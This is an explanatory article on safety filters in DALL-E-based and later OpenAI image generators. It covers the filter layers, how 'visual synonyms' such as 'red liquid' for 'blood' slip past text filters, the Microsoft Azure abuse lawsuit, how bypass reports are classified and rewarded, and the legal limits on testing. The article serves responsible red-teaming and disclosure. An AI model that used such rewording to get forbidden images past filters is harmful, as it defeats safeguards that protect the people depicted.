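# Finding and reporting safety-filter bypasses in image generators built on DALL-E

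## How an image generator inside another company's product is filtered

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E is a family of these generators from the American company OpenAI. Many people used DALL-E without ever opening an OpenAI website, because Microsoft had built it into its own products, including Bing Image Creator and Copilot Designer. Here OpenAI is the model provider, the company that trains the image model and offers it to others. Microsoft is the product vendor, the company that builds the model into its own product. The generator people use inside that product is called an integrated generator.

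Both companies forbid certain images, such as sexually explicit ones, and enforce the ban with safety filters. A safety filter is any control that refuses a request, changes it or withholds the image because of a content policy. A filter bypass occurs when a request yields an image that the policy forbids and the filters should have stopped. Both ordinary users and researchers have found bypasses. Anyone who wants to test for bypasses, or report one to the company that can fix it, first needs to know which filters are applied between the prompt and the image.

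The DALL-E cases are now historical. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 3 in October 2023, switched ChatGPT to a different image model in March 2025, and removed DALL-E 2 and 3 from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, on 12 May 2026. But the newer models have broadly similar filters, and OpenAI described DALL-E 3's filters in enough detail to make them a good place to start.

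### The layers around DALL-E 3

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists six layers of protection. In the earliest, OpenAI tried to remove the most explicit images from the training data, namely graphic sex, graphic violence and some hate symbols. This filter was applied to pictures and captions before training, so it does not check users' requests. A model trained on little gore will probably draw gore badly, but it can still combine harmless things it learned into a scene that the policy forbids.

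For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also deliberately relaxed its broad training-data filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate share of the pictures of women, which biased the model against generating women. Early versions of DALL-E 3 could still produce nudity or sexual content, which OpenAI calls racy content, so the system relied heavily on the layers that act on each request.

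When a ChatGPT user asked for a picture in late 2023, the request went to GPT-4, the language model that then ran ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT could refuse to write the prompt, based on the surrounding conversation as well as the request itself. No picture existed at that stage, so the decision rested on text alone.

Prompt classifiers score the messages between the user and ChatGPT for policy violations, and a violation leads to a refusal. One of these classifiers is OpenAI's Moderation API, a general-purpose text checker. Blocklists are lists of forbidden terms, which OpenAI compiled from its work on DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. A simple blocklist matches strings of letters, so it misses paraphrases and blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word. OpenAI does not say in what order these text checks ran. All of them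 are input filters, which act on the user's text before an image is made.

The prompt rewriting that came with ChatGPT is also an input filter, though a user could easily take it for a convenience. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones, but it also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request that named a basketball star reached DALL-E 3 as a request for "a professional basketball player". The AI news site The Decoder, in *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, described this as a stealth moderation system, which seems fair because the image model often received different words from the ones the user typed. Rewriting could also add things. In another OpenAI example, a fantasy scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged man and a young woman because rewriting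 meant to specify people more diversely went too far.

The last layer is the output classifier, a model that scores the finished image and can block it before the user sees it. For racy images, OpenAI built one by combining CLIP, an existing model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, with a small added model that turns those numbers into a safety score. The classifier takes only the picture as input, so the wording of the request, which can mislead every text layer, affects the score only through what DALL-E 3 drew. The classifier also has no access to context, so it gives the same image the same score whether the image is meant as a medical illustration or as erotica. It covers only the category for which OpenAI trained it, and it had difficulty with images that had one small offensive area in a large innocent scene until OpenAI retrained it on such cases.

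When the classifier flagged an image as racy, the system could, instead of refusing, send the prompt to DALL-E 3 again with a special flag, and the classifier then steered the new image away from whatever had triggered it. OpenAI built this mainly to address harmful images that users had not asked for. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes returned suggestive pictures for innocent requests, most noticeably when the subject was a woman. OpenAI reports that the launch version produced racy or borderline images 0.7% of the time on a test set of prompts meant to provoke the problem. The second attempt makes outside testing harder, because a tame picture may mean that no filter was needed or that one had already acted.

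### Why harmless words get past a text filter

OpenAI uses the term "visual synonym" for harmless words that describe how forbidden content looks. Its published example is "red liquid" in place of "blood".

The weakness arises because the text filter and the image generator process the same words differently. The filter estimates from language whether a request is likely to break the rules. The word "blood" is useful evidence of that, but "red liquid" is much weaker evidence because it could also describe paint, wine or soup. DALL-E 3 learned what things look like from captioned pictures, and in a picture, a red liquid in the wrong setting looks like blood. Adding "red liquid" to a blocklist would fix this one case, but the filter would then also refuse harmless requests that use the phrase. When a filter is too broad and refuses harmless requests, this is called over-blocking, and it means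 longer blocklists can only partly solve the problem.

Filtering by name has the same weakness. Red teamers, whom OpenAI engaged to attack the system before release, obtained recognisable images of public figures without naming them. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness of input classifiers in particular and that the system needs several kinds of safeguard. An output classifier complements an input classifier because it checks the finished picture, where blood is visible whatever the user called it. This helps only if the classifier covers gore and scores that picture correctly.

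One OpenAI test gives some idea of how much each layer blocks. The company took 500 prompts from its early trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures, and ran them through the launch version. The ChatGPT component refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36% or so produced images without one. The 169 prompts that ChatGPT refused never reached the later layers. The published figures are not enough to determine how many of those the image component would have caught on its own, which matters a great deal for a product that uses DALL-E without ChatGPT.

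### How much a second filter adds

If 1,000 forbidden requests go through two filters that each miss 10% of such requests, the first filter misses 100. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of those 100, so 10 requests (1%) get through. If the second filter misses exactly the same requests as the first, all 100 (10%) get through, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate *on the requests the first one missed*. Testing each filter separately does not reveal that second rate.

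DALL-E 3's text filters probably miss many of the same requests. The chatbot refusal, the prompt classifier and the blocklist all take words as input, so a visual synonym weakens all three. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, three filters with independent errors would let through one in a thousand, but three that always fail together would let through one in ten. An output classifier checks the image instead of the words, so it complements a text filter better than another text filter would.

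OpenAI published no overlap figures for DALL-E 3. It did publish them in 2026 for a successor, and there the arithmetic can be checked.

### The models that replaced DALL-E

The replacement for DALL-E 3 arrived in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model the ability to generate images itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this as a new approach that is more capable than the DALL-E series, with safeguards that build on lessons from DALL-E. According to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, the new model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the next part of an image from the parts already generated. DALL-E 3 was a diffusion model, which refines a whole image out of noise. The method for steering a second attempt away from racy content worked inside the diffusion process, so it could not be reused unchanged.

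Developers got the new technology as gpt-image-1 in April 2025, and gpt-image-1.5 followed in December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* to developers set 12 May 2026 as the date for removing DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API. A preconfigured DALL-E version of ChatGPT stayed available for a few more months, and OpenAI set its removal for 30 August, according to Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026). ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the current generation on 4 November for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

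A bypass that someone finds today may well affect a model that OpenAI will shut down within a year. OpenAI's deprecations page for developers lists a shutdown date of 1 December 2026 for gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini. It lists 10 February 2027 for gpt-image-2, the API version of Images 2.0, which is less than ten months after that model's release. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before shutting down an image model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster.

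OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two groups of filters around Images 2.0. Text classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, including pictures the user has uploaded for editing, and later checks the finished image. The monitor takes both text and images as input and was trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI mentions no blocklists in this card.

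To measure the system, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, let the model generate them, and had an automated grader judge each result ten times. In the standard mode 685 of 3,112 images broke the policy. The company then counted how many of the 685 each layer would have caught. It did the same for the thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. Some subtraction on those counts gives the overlap:

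| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Both layers caught it | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Neither, if errors were independent | about 20 (2.9%) | about 56 (12.0%) |
| Neither, if the prompt layer added nothing | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |

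Both results are much closer to independence than to complete overlap. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer also caught and 69% of those it missed. The layers therefore share some weakness, but the gap from independence is only seven images, too few to support a strong conclusion. In thinking mode, the gap almost disappears.

These figures support the design, but they are averages over a prepared set of prompts, and someone looking for a bypass keeps the wording that works. Once they find wording that passes the text layer, only the image layer can block the forbidden image. If its average miss rate held for such requests, it would miss about 13% of forbidden images in standard mode and 23% in thinking mode. The actual rates for these requests could be higher or lower, and OpenAI does not report them.

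The two modes also show why a filter's catch rate is a poor measure of a whole product. The filters caught a much smaller share of the forbidden images in thinking mode than in standard mode, but the share of all generated images that were forbidden and undetected was nearly the same (about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode). OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, so it made fewer forbidden images (6.7% against 22.0%), and perhaps those it still made were harder for the filters to catch.

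OpenAI kept this structure for Images 2.5 but changed some of its parts. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks for policy violations before generation, where the Images 2.0 card described classifiers. It also adds a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and instructions, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine into a malicious edit. OpenAI now describes the monitor as trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as about policy. In principle this is the right way to handle visual synonyms, because a model that can infer what a "red liquid" represents in a scene relies less on the word "blood" appearing in the prompt. But OpenAI gives no separate figure for requests of this kind, so it is unclear how much this helps.

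On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 let through unsafe images 1.09% of the time and the Flare version 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% rate is nearly double the 0.9% that the April counts give for Images 2.0 in standard mode, which suggests that rates from different tests aren't comparable.

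The filters mattered far more for sexual content than for political content. Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the filters blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, the model produced a safe image 90.4% of the time, and the filters blocked only 9.2%. In a product with weaker filters around the same model, failures would appear first in sexual images.

### From the model provider to the user

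Two other companies can stand between the model provider and the user. A cloud host runs a platform that gives developers access to the model, and a product vendor builds on that platform. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is one such host. In the example code on its *GPT Image 2* page, a developer sends the prompt to a Cloudflare address with a Cloudflare key and names OpenAI's model in the request. A user of the resulting app may never learn that Cloudflare or OpenAI is involved.

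One company can also hold several places in the chain. For DALL-E 3, Microsoft was cloud host, product vendor and a supplier of filtering technology. In the model's acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, for the infrastructure on which it trained the model, and the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment. OpenAI also used a Microsoft image-checking service to clean the training labels for its own output classifier.

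Some safety layers may be lost when another company builds the model into its product. Filtering of the training data affects every product that uses the model, because it shaped the model itself. Chatbot refusals and prompt rewriting were functions of ChatGPT, so a vendor that connected DALL-E 3 to a search page or a design tool did not get them unless it built an equivalent. Classifiers on the prompt and the image are part of the software around the model, so whether they apply depends on which company runs that software and how it configures them.

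OpenAI's red teamers tested DALL-E 3 through both the API and ChatGPT. In 2023, OpenAI stated that the two had "differing system level mitigations" in some cases and could therefore produce different results. It listed ChatGPT refusals as a measure against racy content, qualified with "where applicable". The red-team examples in the DALL-E 3 system card come from ChatGPT, so they are only indirect evidence about Bing Image Creator or any other integrated generator.

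Developers still choose between two routes described in OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. With the Image API, the software calls an image model directly. With the Responses API, a chat model calls the image generator as a tool. The guide recommends the Image API for generating a single image from a single prompt. That route has no chat model that could refuse the request, though other filters can still apply.

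In OpenAI's test of DALL-E 3 with 500 prompts about public figures, the ChatGPT component refused about a third. This gives a rough idea of how much more a product without a chat layer would have to rely on its other filters for such prompts. A vendor whose customers complain about refusals still has a commercial reason to omit the chat layer, and may not notice the lost filtering.

In October 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft were adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT and Bing Image Creator. The Decoder reported that Bing users soon made pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob flying a plane towards two towers that resembled the World Trade Center. In ChatGPT, the rewriting step was meant to replace branded material with generic descriptions. Nobody outside the two companies could tell from the pictures alone whether Bing had a similar step that failed or had none.

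## Deciding whether a finding is a filter bypass, and whether the companies treat it as a flaw

A shocking picture from an image generator is not always a filter bypass. The generator may have drawn something the user never asked for, the company may allow the picture, or the company may forbid it but have no filter for it. These cases need different fixes, often by different teams, so it helps to work out which one occurred before reporting it.

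### Four questions about the image

Four questions sort most findings:

1. Does a written policy forbid the image?
2. Was a filter meant to stop it?
3. Did the request seek it?
4. Did the user see it?

If all four answers are yes, the finding is a filter bypass. Other combinations point to something else:

| Policy forbids it | Filter meant to stop it | Request sought it | User saw it | Finding |
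|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Filter bypass |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Missing filter |
| No | Either | Yes | Yes | Objectionable but allowed content |
| Either | Either | No | Yes | Unsolicited harmful output, if the image is harmful |
| Either | Either | Either | No | No harmful image reached the user |

A policy here means published text, such as terms of use, not the tester's own sense of what is acceptable. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access, summarizes the company's code of conduct for generative AI services. The code bans sexually explicit or suggestive images, threats, content that demeans people for traits such as race or religion, and deceptive material about elections or health. These bans apply regardless of the customer's filter settings.

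It is harder for an outsider to determine whether a filter was meant to stop the image. For example, Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to other companies through the Azure OpenAI Service, whose filters score prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four levels from safe to high. Customers can adjust which levels the filters block, although only customers whom Microsoft has approved get full control. A product vendor may therefore have picked a lenient setting, in which case a forbidden image can reach the user while every filter works as configured. This is not a bypass, and the remedy is a stricter setting. A tester who cannot tell whether a filter was meant to stop the image should record the answer as unknown and call the finding a suspected bypass.

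A request counts as asking for an image if its words together describe that image, even if each word is harmless. OpenAI's "red liquid" example is a request for blood if the rest of the scene allows no other reading. One useful check is whether an ordinary person reading the request would expect the resulting picture. The tester's hopes don't matter, because any other user could send the same words. Someone who sends an innocent request two hundred times hoping for a harmful image has still found an unsolicited harmful output.

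An image counts as seen once the product displays it or the API returns it. If the product shows only a refusal, the filters worked, even if the model had already drawn something forbidden. Azure customers can choose to receive content before the filter runs, and an image delivered that way still counts as seen if a warning arrives later.

None of the four questions covers how the person got into the service. Someone who uses another customer's stolen credentials has gained unauthorised access even if they generate only harmless images. Unauthorised access and a filter bypass can occur together, but they are separate problems and need different fixes.

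### A sexualised figure and a violent scene

Suppose a user sends a neutral request for a picture of an office worker and gets a sexualised figure. Microsoft's code of conduct bans suggestive content, and OpenAI built its output classifier for DALL-E 3 to catch it, but the picture still reached the user. Because the user did not ask for such content, this is an unsolicited harmful output rather than a filter bypass. The output filter's failure is still worth reporting, because the company could fix either the filter or the model's tendency to draw such figures. A stricter text filter would not help, since the request contains nothing suspicious.

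People may well disagree about whether a particular figure is sexual enough to break the policy. In this case the disagreement affects how serious the finding is, but not what to call it. A picture that a company would allow on request can still harm a user who didn't ask for it, such as a child doing homework or an employee sharing a screen.

A violent scene is harder to classify if the policy does not name it. In the complaint, Microsoft says its code of conduct bans threats and the promotion of physical harm against individuals or groups. On a plain reading, a picture of a bloody battlefield with no message attached neither threatens anyone nor promotes physical harm. But violence is one of the four categories that the Azure filters score, so a filter may block a picture that no clearly worded rule forbids. If the same picture gets through, the finding is objectionable but allowed content,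 not a bypass.

According to the same complaint, OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E did not allow users to generate violent content, so the battlefield picture could be a bypass under OpenAI's policy but allowed under the product vendor's. A tester who finds such a picture should name the policy they relied on, give its date, and quote the relevant sentence. If no sentence fits, it is more honest to report a gap in the policy. The company may still want to know about the picture, but someone has to set a rule before the picture can count as a bypass.

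### The stolen Azure access

A lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 shows why it is necessary to distinguish unauthorised access from filter bypasses. According to an account Microsoft published in May 2025, its AI incident team noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team cancelled the code but soon found more stolen codes on an anonymous message board, and the case grew into a company-wide security response.

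Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case as filed on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft first sued ten people whose names it did not know. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website the group relied on. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

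Microsoft alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials and custom software to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed its safeguards, and made thousands of harmful images with DALL-E, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's later summary of its cases, describes a court-ordered seizure of the group's domains but no judgment on the claims.

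The complaint divides the unnamed users into two groups, and the answers to the four questions differ between them. Microsoft alleges that four users made forbidden images of celebrities with the stolen access. If so, they had unauthorised access and bypassed the filters. Three others allegedly used the same stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's terms. They bypassed no content filter in the sense used here, but Microsoft still sued them. Its claim against all seven under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, concerns unauthorised entry into its computers.

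The other claims are similar. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists copyright-law circumvention, false designation of origin, racketeering, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and tortious interference with contracts. None of these is for making a forbidden image as such, so the case is weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat someone who found a bypass while using their own account.

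One passage in the complaint directly concerns the filters. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that its Azure software is such a work and that its system of access keys is such a measure. It adds that the defendants also circumvented its content filters, and so reached parts of the software they otherwise couldn't have. As an alternative to its actual damages, it asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for 2,500 acts.

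If a court accepted the argument about filters in a case without stolen keys, bypassing a filter from a legitimate account could become a copyright matter. Microsoft pleaded the filter bypass and the stolen keys together, so the court may never decide that question. Still, a company's lawyers can describe a filter as a security barrier, as Microsoft's did, even when its bounty programme does not pay for getting past it.

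### How Microsoft classifies a report

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports of security flaws in the company's products. It rates AI flaws using the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. One type of flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make a model produce something unintended. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets the attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user first has to click on something, the rating drops to important.

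Microsoft assesses what it calls content-related issues separately. For these, the MSRC decides only whether an issue is in or out of scope for investigation, and gives no severity rating. It focuses on finished services that are open to the public or built into Microsoft products. It also considers how detailed the model's response is, how available the information is elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. The current categories are:

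| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Harmful uses of these materials, where the content reveals information that is hard to find publicly |
| Information integrity | False, misleading or incomplete content meant to deceive the public |
| Election integrity | Distorted or invented election information meant to mislead |
| Sexual content | Sexual violence, exploitation and graphic sexual material |
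| Hate speech | Hatred, discrimination or violence directed at people for a protected characteristic |
| Self-harm | Encouragement or glorification of suicide or self-injury |
| Inciting violence | Encouragement or glorification of violence, including threats |
| Inappropriate language | Slurs, profanity and insults |
| Fairness | Unequal treatment or worse service for a demographic group |
| Malicious uses | Content that makes harmful or illegal acts much easier |
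| Child sexual exploitation and abuse material | The MSRC cannot accept these reports and sends people to in-product reporting or Microsoft's Report a Concern page |

Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive and welcomes reports about safety and societal harm. That matters for images because some categories are narrower than the company's own rules. The code of conduct bans suggestive content, but the sexual content category mentions only graphic material, exploitation and sexual violence. A mildly sexualised image of an office worker might therefore break the code but fall outside the category. If the generator sexualises women much more often than men, the fairness category may be a better fit. The bloody battlefield might also fall outside the categories, since it doesn't obviously encourage or glorify violence.

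The classification includes harmful output that the user did not request. Microsoft attributes content-related issues to malfunctions as well as malicious use, so a reporter does not have to show that anyone attacked the system.

A report that is in scope for investigation may not earn money. Microsoft's bug bounty for Copilot, the *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays outsiders $250 to $30,000 for reporting security vulnerabilities, but content-related issues do not typically earn an award. Researchers can still submit them through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the security impact. Content-related issues also typically earn nothing under Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software.

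Earlier versions of the bounty rules were easier to misread. When Microsoft announced its first AI bounty in October 2023, with awards of up to $15,000, it named Bing Image Creator as an eligible product. Someone who got a forbidden picture out of it could reasonably have expected a reward, but Microsoft's severity rules already excluded manipulated responses that only the attacker saw. By November 2024, Microsoft had added that exclusion to the bounty page, along with one for offensive chat responses. The current Copilot list does not name Bing Image Creator.

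### How OpenAI classifies a report

OpenAI has two public bounty programmes. Its security bounty covers conventional flaws, such as ways to reach other people's data. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An older version of the rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, from when the top reward was $20,000, excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an additional security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

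On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The programme covers attacks on AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. Most filter bypasses are out of scope, because the programme excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and general bypasses of the content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. If a flaw lets someone use features or data beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security bounty. The teams running the two bounties can pass reports to each other.

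As an exception, OpenAI may reward a finding outside the listed categories, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would fix it. Suppose a programming mistake makes a product run its output classifier on new pictures but not on edited ones. If that lets users make sexual images of real people, the harm is fairly direct, and there is a specific fix, which is to run the classifier on edited pictures too. A new visual synonym would be much harder to fit under the exception, because a proper fix might mean retraining a classifier.

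OpenAI's exception refers to harm to users, which leaves unclear whether it covers a person who appears in a fake intimate image but has never used an OpenAI product. Excluding that person would be odd, and OpenAI probably doesn't intend to, but it would help to explain in the report who gets hurt and how.

Microsoft tells bounty hunters to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI normally excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program. Someone who gets past the filters in a Microsoft product may therefore have a valid content report for one or both companies but no chance of being paid by either.

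### Whether a bypass is a security vulnerability

People who want companies to treat bypasses as security vulnerabilities can argue that a filter is a control against people who try to get past it, so it has failed when they succeed, much as a login page has failed if it accepts a wrong password. Microsoft already recognises a closely related attack called input perturbation, in which an attacker changes an input so that a model misjudges it. Rewording a request does roughly the same to a text filter. The label also matters in practice, because a finding classed as a security vulnerability gets a severity rating and usually the chance of a reward.

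In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), Microsoft counts manipulating a model's response as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. If only the attacker sees the result, the company considers it out of scope. Someone who tricks a generator into drawing gore, for example, has not obtained anyone's data or gained new privileges. Microsoft asked researchers to send such findings to the product's feedback channel, as they would other non-security bugs.

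This reply is convincing for a gory picture that its maker keeps private. It is much weaker for a sexual image of a real person, because the main victim is the person in the picture, as with the celebrities in the Azure case, and not the user who requested it. Microsoft could answer that the serious harm comes later, when someone shares the image. But security teams usually treat a data leak as serious before anyone sells the stolen data, and the same standard seems to apply here.

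OpenAI has argued against treating bypasses as flaws because they are hard to fix. In the older rules for its security bounty, it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. There is a lot of truth in this. A programmer can close a hole in a login page and confirm that it is closed, but visual synonyms have no such clean fix because longer blocklists also block harmless prompts.

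But OpenAI does not apply this argument consistently. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts prompt injections against AI agents if they work at least 50% of the time, so a flaw can qualify even if it depends on a model's unpredictable behaviour. The company also pays for some jailbreaks. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 in a private programme on biological risks. Researchers there have to defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI defined in advance, so it is clear what counts as success. Microsoft reports that it addressed the bypass methods it found in the Azure case. Bypasses can evidently be specific enough to test, reward and act on, though neither example shows that every bypass has a neat repair.

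The number of possible reports is probably a better argument against open bounties. At the 1.09% rate that OpenAI measured for the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 10,000 adversarial prompts would yield about 109 forbidden pictures. A company that paid for each one might be paying repeatedly for the same weakness, and it would be giving people a reason to make the images it wants to prevent.

Companies could pay for each distinct weakness, as ordinary bounties do when they reward only the first report of a bug. But it is hard to decide when two wordings expose the same weakness. Two visual synonyms for blood might get past the filter for the same reason or for different ones, and an outsider cannot see inside the filter to find out. Until companies have a workable way to tell, OpenAI's approach of running narrow campaigns with a defined target seems more practical than a standing reward for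 any bypass.

That is a reason to limit payments, but not to leave content reports without a severity rating. Microsoft could rate them by how badly the images hurt someone and how reliably the bypass works, without calling them security vulnerabilities. Currently, a fake sexual image of a real person and a swear word on a cartoon sign can get the same label, "In Scope".

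## Setting legal and ethical limits before testing

A successful test of an image filter produces a picture that the filter should have blocked. A gory picture may only be unpleasant, but making some other images is a crime, whatever the reason. So before sending the first prompt, a tester needs to decide which images they will never try to make, whose permission they need, how they will store the results and when they will stop.

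A useful rule is to assume that the filter will fail on every request. If the resulting picture would be illegal, or would seriously harm a real person, the tester should not send the request. The tester can't count on the filter to keep the test lawful, because the purpose of the test is to find requests that get past it.

### Sexual images of children

No outside tester should make a sexual image of a child, or request one to see whether a filter would block it. This limit has no exceptions, and it covers drawings and images of invented children as well as realistic images.

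The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK, including when AI produced them. British law has covered "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, since a 1994 amendment. A separate offence from 2009 covers some images that are obviously artificial. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson notes that many AI images fall between these categories, which can make it unclear which offence applies. This uncertainty creates a problem for prosecutors, but it does not make it safe for a tester to generate such images.

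US law is more contested. Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) concludes that the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but not other kinds, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a blog post by the law firm Traverse Legal, warns AI companies that a federal statute, Section 1466A, can apply even if no real child exists, though a firm's marketing is weak evidence of how a court would rule. Pfefferkorn also expects platforms to report all of this material, protected or not, so a tester could face an investigation long before any court considered the constitutional argument.

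In November 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, warned that testers could commit an offence even if they created criminal images by accident (IWF (2025)). Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also wants online services to ban users who generate such material and keep them from returning. This is expected to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

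### The UK provision for authorised testing

The ban on making these images also stops companies from checking directly that their filters block them. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies either cannot legally test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or face significant legal risk if they do. Developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated child abuse material from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

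Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. These sections allow a minister to make regulations that create a defence for people whom the government has authorised to test. A tester is therefore protected only if the regulations are in force and the government has authorised that tester.

Few testers are likely to qualify for the defence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects a small number of organisations to test under strict conditions. The regulations can let the government charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, and fine testers who break its conditions. A freelance researcher with a Copilot account should assume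 the defence will not cover them.

Section 112 lists the offences for which the government can create a defence, so it shows what else a tester should avoid making. The list includes possessing extreme pornography, and creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult.

The Act extends an existing offence of possessing guidance on child sexual abuse to cover guidance on creating images of it. This change had not come into force by late August 2026. Once it does, a tester's notes on which wording produces these images could be illegal to keep, even if they contain no pictures.

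The United States has no equivalent scheme. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers propose that Congress create a safe harbor (legal protection for good-faith testers) so that companies can test their models for this material without fear of prosecution.

### Sexual images of real people

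Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime under English law since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). It is unclear whether typing a prompt into a generator counts as requesting, but if the filter fails, the tester has probably created the image. Using a celebrity's photograph is no safer than using a private person's, because being famous does not amount to consent.

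Using a consenting adult volunteer would change the legal position, because the offence depends on a lack of consent or of a reasonable belief in consent. But the company may still forbid the image, and it may keep a copy that the volunteer cannot delete. Testers can answer most questions about the filter with less intrusive tests, so using a volunteer is rarely worthwhile.

The European Union instead regulates the AI systems themselves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to add a ban. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems that generate CSAM, or that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the ban applies from 2 December 2026, with penalties in the Act's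 top tier.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that the provisional deal EU negotiators reached in May banned both apps built for this purpose and systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. The deal also included a rule for deployers, the AI Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. A university or consultancy that tests filters could be a deployer, so it should take legal advice before testing anything close to this category.

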